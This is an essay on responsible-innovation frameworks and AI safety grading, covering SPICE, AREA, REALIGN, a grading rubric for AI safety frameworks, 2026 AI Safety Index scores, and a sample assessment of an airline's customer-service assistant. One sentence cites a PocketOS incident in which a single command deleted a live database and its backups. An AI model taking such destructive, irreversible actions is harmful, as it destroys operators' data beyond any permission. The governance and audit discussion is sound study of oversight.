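Fondazione Bassetti's review *Developing a Framework for Responsible Innovation* (2013) describes the framework's first serious trial. SPICE was a British research project on cooling the climate by putting particles into the stratosphere, and its team wanted to test a small delivery system attached to a balloon. An independent panel first had to judge the team's answers to five criteria. Two were conventional and required the team to manage the risks and comply with regulations. The other three required it to communicate the project's purpose clearly, describe possible applications and effects and keep them under review, and find ways to understand the views of the public and other interested groups.

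The panel advised a delay. During preparations for a presentation, it emerged that one of the investigators had filed a patent, which raised a possible conflict of interest. Outsiders were also debating the test's political symbolism. The team eventually cancelled the test, citing regulatory problems as well.

Fondazione Bassetti sees this as evidence that a responsible process can change a project's direction. The panel's advice did cause the delay, but the patent, the regulatory doubts and the political debate were also reasons for cancellation, and one case isn't enough to separate their effects. None of the five criteria concerned patents, so the delay may have helped mainly by allowing time for an unexpected problem to emerge. The researchers who developed the framework joined after the project was funded, when the research council had already decided that the work should go ahead.

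### From four dimensions to checklists

Few organisations have a panel of experts to question them, so others have turned the ideas into checklists, of which there are now many. *Responsible innovation scholarship*, a review of the *Journal of Responsible Innovation*'s first ten years, lists more than 60 related concepts that the journal's contributors have used. The table shows what happened to the original dimensions in three later versions.

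| 2013 framework | AREA (2013) | REALIGN (January 2026) | Responsible Research with AI (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipation | Anticipate | Part of reflexivity and leadership | Monitoring |
| Reflexivity | Reflect | Reflexivity | Disclosure |
| Inclusion | Engage | Inclusion | Proportionality |
| Responsiveness | Act | Adaptability | Differentiation |

AREA comes from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British research funder. Under it, researchers describe the possible effects of their work, reflect on its purposes and uncertainties, invite wider discussion of them, and use the results to influence its direction. Leslie (2020), in *Tackling COVID-19 through responsible AI innovation*, added a first step, *consider context*, and called the result CARE and Act. Leslie's reason is that people can't anticipate a system's effects without knowing the setting. In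 an overwhelmed hospital, for example, doctors have little time to question a model's advice, and frightened patients may not be able to give proper consent. The airline's developers would likewise need to know how its service desk works during a storm.

The sequence is easy to remember and apply, but it makes responsiveness look like the last step of a project. An airline could complete every step before launch and still have no way to change its assistant a year later. Leslie recommends using the sequence continuously, which would help, but a project team can act on what it learns only if it has the authority and money to do so. AREA also directs reflection mainly at the project. The 2013 framework drew on the sociologist Brian Wynne's argument that responsibility makes reflexivity a public matter, and it extended self-examination to institutions such as research funders.

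De Togni and colleagues, who work on care robots, wrote the REALIGN toolkit partly in response to box-ticking. They argue that organisations often bring in social scientists and members of the public late, to help sell a nearly finished product. The toolkit extends responsibility over a technology's whole life, including maintenance and repair. A checklist that stopped at launch would miss the problems in one of their cases, a doll-shaped companion robot called Hyodol. More than 12,000 of these robots have gone to older people living alone in South Korea. Welfare centres distribute them and care workers manage their daily use, but nobody is clearly responsible for long-term maintenance, retrieval or data. When a centre's two-year contract ends, a user may suddenly lose the robot.

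REALIGN has no separate pillar for anticipation, however, so a busy organisation could easily fail to make anyone responsible for it. It also replaces responsiveness with the weaker idea of adaptability. The five actions that De Togni and colleagues recommend under adaptability include acting on feedback, running pilot tests and training users, but not stopping a project. A company could follow all five and still keep refining a product that it ought to withdraw.

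*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) offers the most measurable version of these principles, called Responsible Research with AI and designed for universities, journals and research funders. Anticipation becomes monitoring, through indicators of compliance and effects. Reflexivity becomes disclosure, which requires researchers to state how they used AI at each stage of their work. Responsiveness becomes differentiation, so requirements vary with a researcher's career stage and way of using AI. For example, a doctoral student might have to outline a program's logic before asking a model for code. Inclusion becomes proportionality, so that the rules don't impose costs that poorly funded researchers can't meet.

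An auditor can check all of these, but each is narrower than the original idea. Monitoring tracks indicators chosen in advance, so it can miss harms nobody expected. A researcher can disclose every use of AI without questioning any assumptions. Having different rules for students and professors may be sensible, but responsiveness means changing the rules when the facts change. Proportionality can reduce the burden on people, but it doesn't give them a say.

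Castellacci and colleagues' disclosure rules also return to the calculation that the 2013 framework was meant to supplement. They set the level of disclosure by multiplying the probability that an AI error goes unnoticed by the harm it would do in the literature, so statistical analysis requires more disclosure than polishing English. This is a good way to regulate known uses of AI in research, where reviewers can't see what a model contributed, but it would be a poor way to assess whether an airline is ready for unexpected events.

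### Grading AI developers

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes a way to grade the policies in which AI companies explain how they will keep catastrophic risks acceptable. Graders use 21 indicators to give each policy seven marks, each from A to F. The paper defines a catastrophe as at least 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in economic costs, which excludes failures such as an airline's wrong refunds, but the method would suit smaller risks too.

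One of the seven criteria is robustness, which here means how well the policy allows for new risks and for failures of the company's own tests and safeguards. It has four indicators:

- *Safety margins*: the company introduces safeguards before its tests show that they are necessary, or makes them stronger than necessary.
- *Redundancy*: it uses several complementary methods to find and reduce risks.
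- *Stress testing*: it imagines that the policy has failed and works out why (a "pre-mortem"), checks it against worst cases, or pays outsiders to attack its assumptions.
- *Revision*: it keeps the policy up to date and, ideally, states the conditions under which the policy stops being valid.

Stress testing is a form of anticipation. It is also a form of reflexivity when outsiders challenge the company's assumptions. Revision is close to responsiveness. Inclusion is largely missing, because the rubric includes review by independent experts but no role for the people a failure would hurt.

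Graders have to check more than an organisation's documents, even for something as technical as redundancy. Two safeguards that each miss 10% of failures will together miss only 1% if they fail independently, but 10% if they always miss the same failures. At PocketOS, one command deleted both the live database and its backups.

Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to apply the rubric: a survey of experts, preferably more than 20; a Delphi study, in which experts discuss their grades and can then change them; or an audit with access to confidential information. An audit is the most promising for reflexivity and responsiveness, since outsiders rarely see a company's internal debates. Alaga and colleagues admit that many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively, that graders may struggle to tell the six grades apart, and that the criteria are weighted equally although they are probably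 not equally important.

The best-known published ratings come from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) appeared in July and covers nine companies. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*, the index rates them on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing, using public data and information from the companies.

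eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the leading scores as 2.66 for Anthropic (a C+), 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind (both a C). These fit the usual American scale, on which a C is 2.0 and a B is 3.0. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed, with Mistral last. OpenAI led in risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a variety of outside testers.

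Small differences between these scores mean little. Suppose eight graders mark a company independently and their marks have a standard deviation of one full grade. Their average has a standard error of 1/√8, or 0.35, which is nearly as large as the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. With 20 graders it would be 0.22. A company's willingness to answer questions may also affect its score. Fortune (2025) reported that only five of the eight companies in the previous edition had returned the institute's survey.

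Companies also did poorly on anticipation in that edition. Every company received a D or an F for existential safety, and the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that companies trying to build superintelligence had no plan for managing it safely. The July edition raises a problem with treating revision as a merit. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that, according to the reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Those changes are also revisions, so a grader has to establish whether a company changed its policy because it had learned something about the risk or because the old promise had become inconvenient.

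The index also combines everything into one overall grade, which Alaga and colleagues advise against because it hides important differences. A business choosing a model for customer service should care more about risk assessment and current harms than about plans for superintelligence, but the overall grade combines all three.

The Linux Foundation's *Responsible Generative AI Framework (RGAF) Version 0.9* (LF AI & Data, 2025) offers guidance to people who build or use open-source generative AI, and is not intended to become regulation. Its nine dimensions include "Robust, Reliable & Safe" and "Accountable & Rectifiable", the latter of which comes closest to responsiveness. The framework does not grade anyone, but in April 2026 LF AI & Data published a list of about 30 free tools for building and testing systems, and marked which dimensions each one serves.

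This makes it the most immediately useful of the three for the airline's engineers, who could install several of the tools the same day. But the tools examine software and data, so they couldn't reveal that a manager had ignored a warning. Even "Accessible & Inclusive" changes its meaning in practice, because the extra tools LF AI & Data recommends for it check whether people with disabilities can use a web page. That is valuable, but it doesn't give those people any influence over what the airline builds.

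### Assessing the airline

An assessor could start with one question per dimension and ask for something that happened, with a date.

| Dimension | Question | Evidence that counts | Mere paperwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipation | Which failure did you prepare for before it occurred? | A pre-mortem from before launch led staff to build a plain cancellation form, and they have used it in a practice outage | A risk register that lists "AI errors: medium" |
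| Reflexivity | Which of your own assumptions turned out to be wrong? | Managers assumed that complaints reveal most errors, had staff read 300 conversations without complaints, and changed their monitoring after finding wrong baggage limits | A statement of values, or a certificate showing that everyone took an ethics course |
| Inclusion | Whose objection changed the assistant? | Passengers who use dictation software tried a prototype, and the airline added a step that reads amounts back to them | A satisfaction survey of app users after launch |
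| Responsiveness | How quickly can you stop the assistant from doing harm, and who may do it? | Logs show a duty manager switching off the refund tool at night, within minutes and without asking permission | A policy that refers incidents to a committee that meets every quarter |

The evidence in each row records a decision that the activity changed. The paperwork could look the same even if nobody had learned anything. It still has a use, because a duty manager needs a written rule that grants the authority to switch off the tool. But the rule alone doesn't show that the switch works or that anyone would dare to use it.

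The assessor should choose some of the cases, because the airline will present its best ones. Picking five complaints at random and following each through the company would show where warnings stop being passed on. To assess reflexivity, the assessor should talk to people who disagreed with a decision as well as those who made it.

Averaging the four results would be a mistake. Suppose the airline scores 4 out of 4 for anticipation, reflexivity and inclusion, and 0 for responsiveness. Its average is 3, which looks good even though the company does nothing about the problems it foresees, its own part in them or the concerns it hears. Stilgoe and his co-authors insisted that the dimensions work only as a connected whole. Reporting the four scores separately, with the lowest first, would be consistent with that.

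### Does a good process prevent failures?

Critics object that all of this rewards process over outcome. A company can hold the workshops and publish the policy without changing what it does. Alaga and colleagues call it "safety washing" when a company makes its safety policy sound better than it is. *Responsible innovation scholarship* cites a related criticism, that frameworks built on discussion give too little weight to politics. At the airline, the manager who chairs the "what if" session may also have a bonus that depends on replacing staff with the assistant, a conflict of interest that better questions won't remove.

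Castellacci and colleagues describe how every major academic publisher issued rules on disclosing AI use within months of ChatGPT's release, faster than publishers had ever adapted their rules before. An assessor in 2023 could have given them the highest rating for responsiveness. Three years later, only 1% to 2% of papers disclose AI use in the fields where researchers have measured disclosure, although use is widespread. Authors have a good reason not to disclose it, since doing so lowers a manuscript's perceived quality by 0.32 points on a five-point scale.

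Castellacci and colleagues cite an audit that found the rate of fabricated references in medical papers rose from one per 2,828 papers in 2023 to one per 277 in early 2026. Publishers' rules may have prevented an even larger increase, since far more researchers now use AI. But how quickly publishers wrote them was a poor guide to how the rate would change.

Defenders reply that nobody can measure the outcomes of unforeseen events in advance, so an assessor who wants to act before the harm can assess only the process. Fondazione Bassetti also holds that efforts to make innovation responsible should focus on the process and involve the people who make decisions within a project. The philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven, whom *Responsible innovation scholarship* quotes, says a framework has to help people apply their values when and where they can still make a difference.

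Outcomes are also a noisy measure after the event. Suppose a careful airline has a 10% chance of a serious AI incident each year and a careless one has a 30% chance. In any given year, the probability that both have an incident or neither does is

0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 66%.

A year's results would therefore fail to distinguish the two airlines two times out of three, and 7% of the time (0.1 × 0.7) the careful airline would look worse. This is a strong argument for examining the process, if a good process makes incidents less likely.

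The grading instruments don't test that link. Alaga and colleagues illustrate their rubric with marks for five invented policies, so they have no failures to compare the marks with. eWeek points out that the index's scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use. A proper test would be difficult because, with only nine companies, the rank correlation between scores and failures would have to be about 0.7 to reach the usual standard of statistical significance.

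Counting the failures would be harder still. Anthropic and OpenAI, which rank first and second in the index, have both published long accounts of their own faults. A company that published nothing would appear to have no failures, so a count based on public reports would put candid companies at a disadvantage. The researcher would need independent monitoring of every company's service, and would have to allow for how many people use each one and for what.

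The defenders' argument has a gap, because an event can be a complete surprise to the airline's staff even though somebody else planned it. An outside examiner could plant a few dozen bookings with impossible dates in the live database, under invented names and with any refunds going to an account the airline controls. The examiner would then record how long staff take to notice, who stops the refunds, and whether the same trick still works three months later. These are outcomes that the airline can't produce by writing a better policy. Kejriwal's proposal that a separate team should write secret tests for AI systems rests on the same idea.

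Such drills can include only events that somebody has imagined. Staff who expect a drill may also be unusually alert, so the dates should be random and few people should know them. The examiner needs a way to end the exercise at once if real passengers start to suffer from it.
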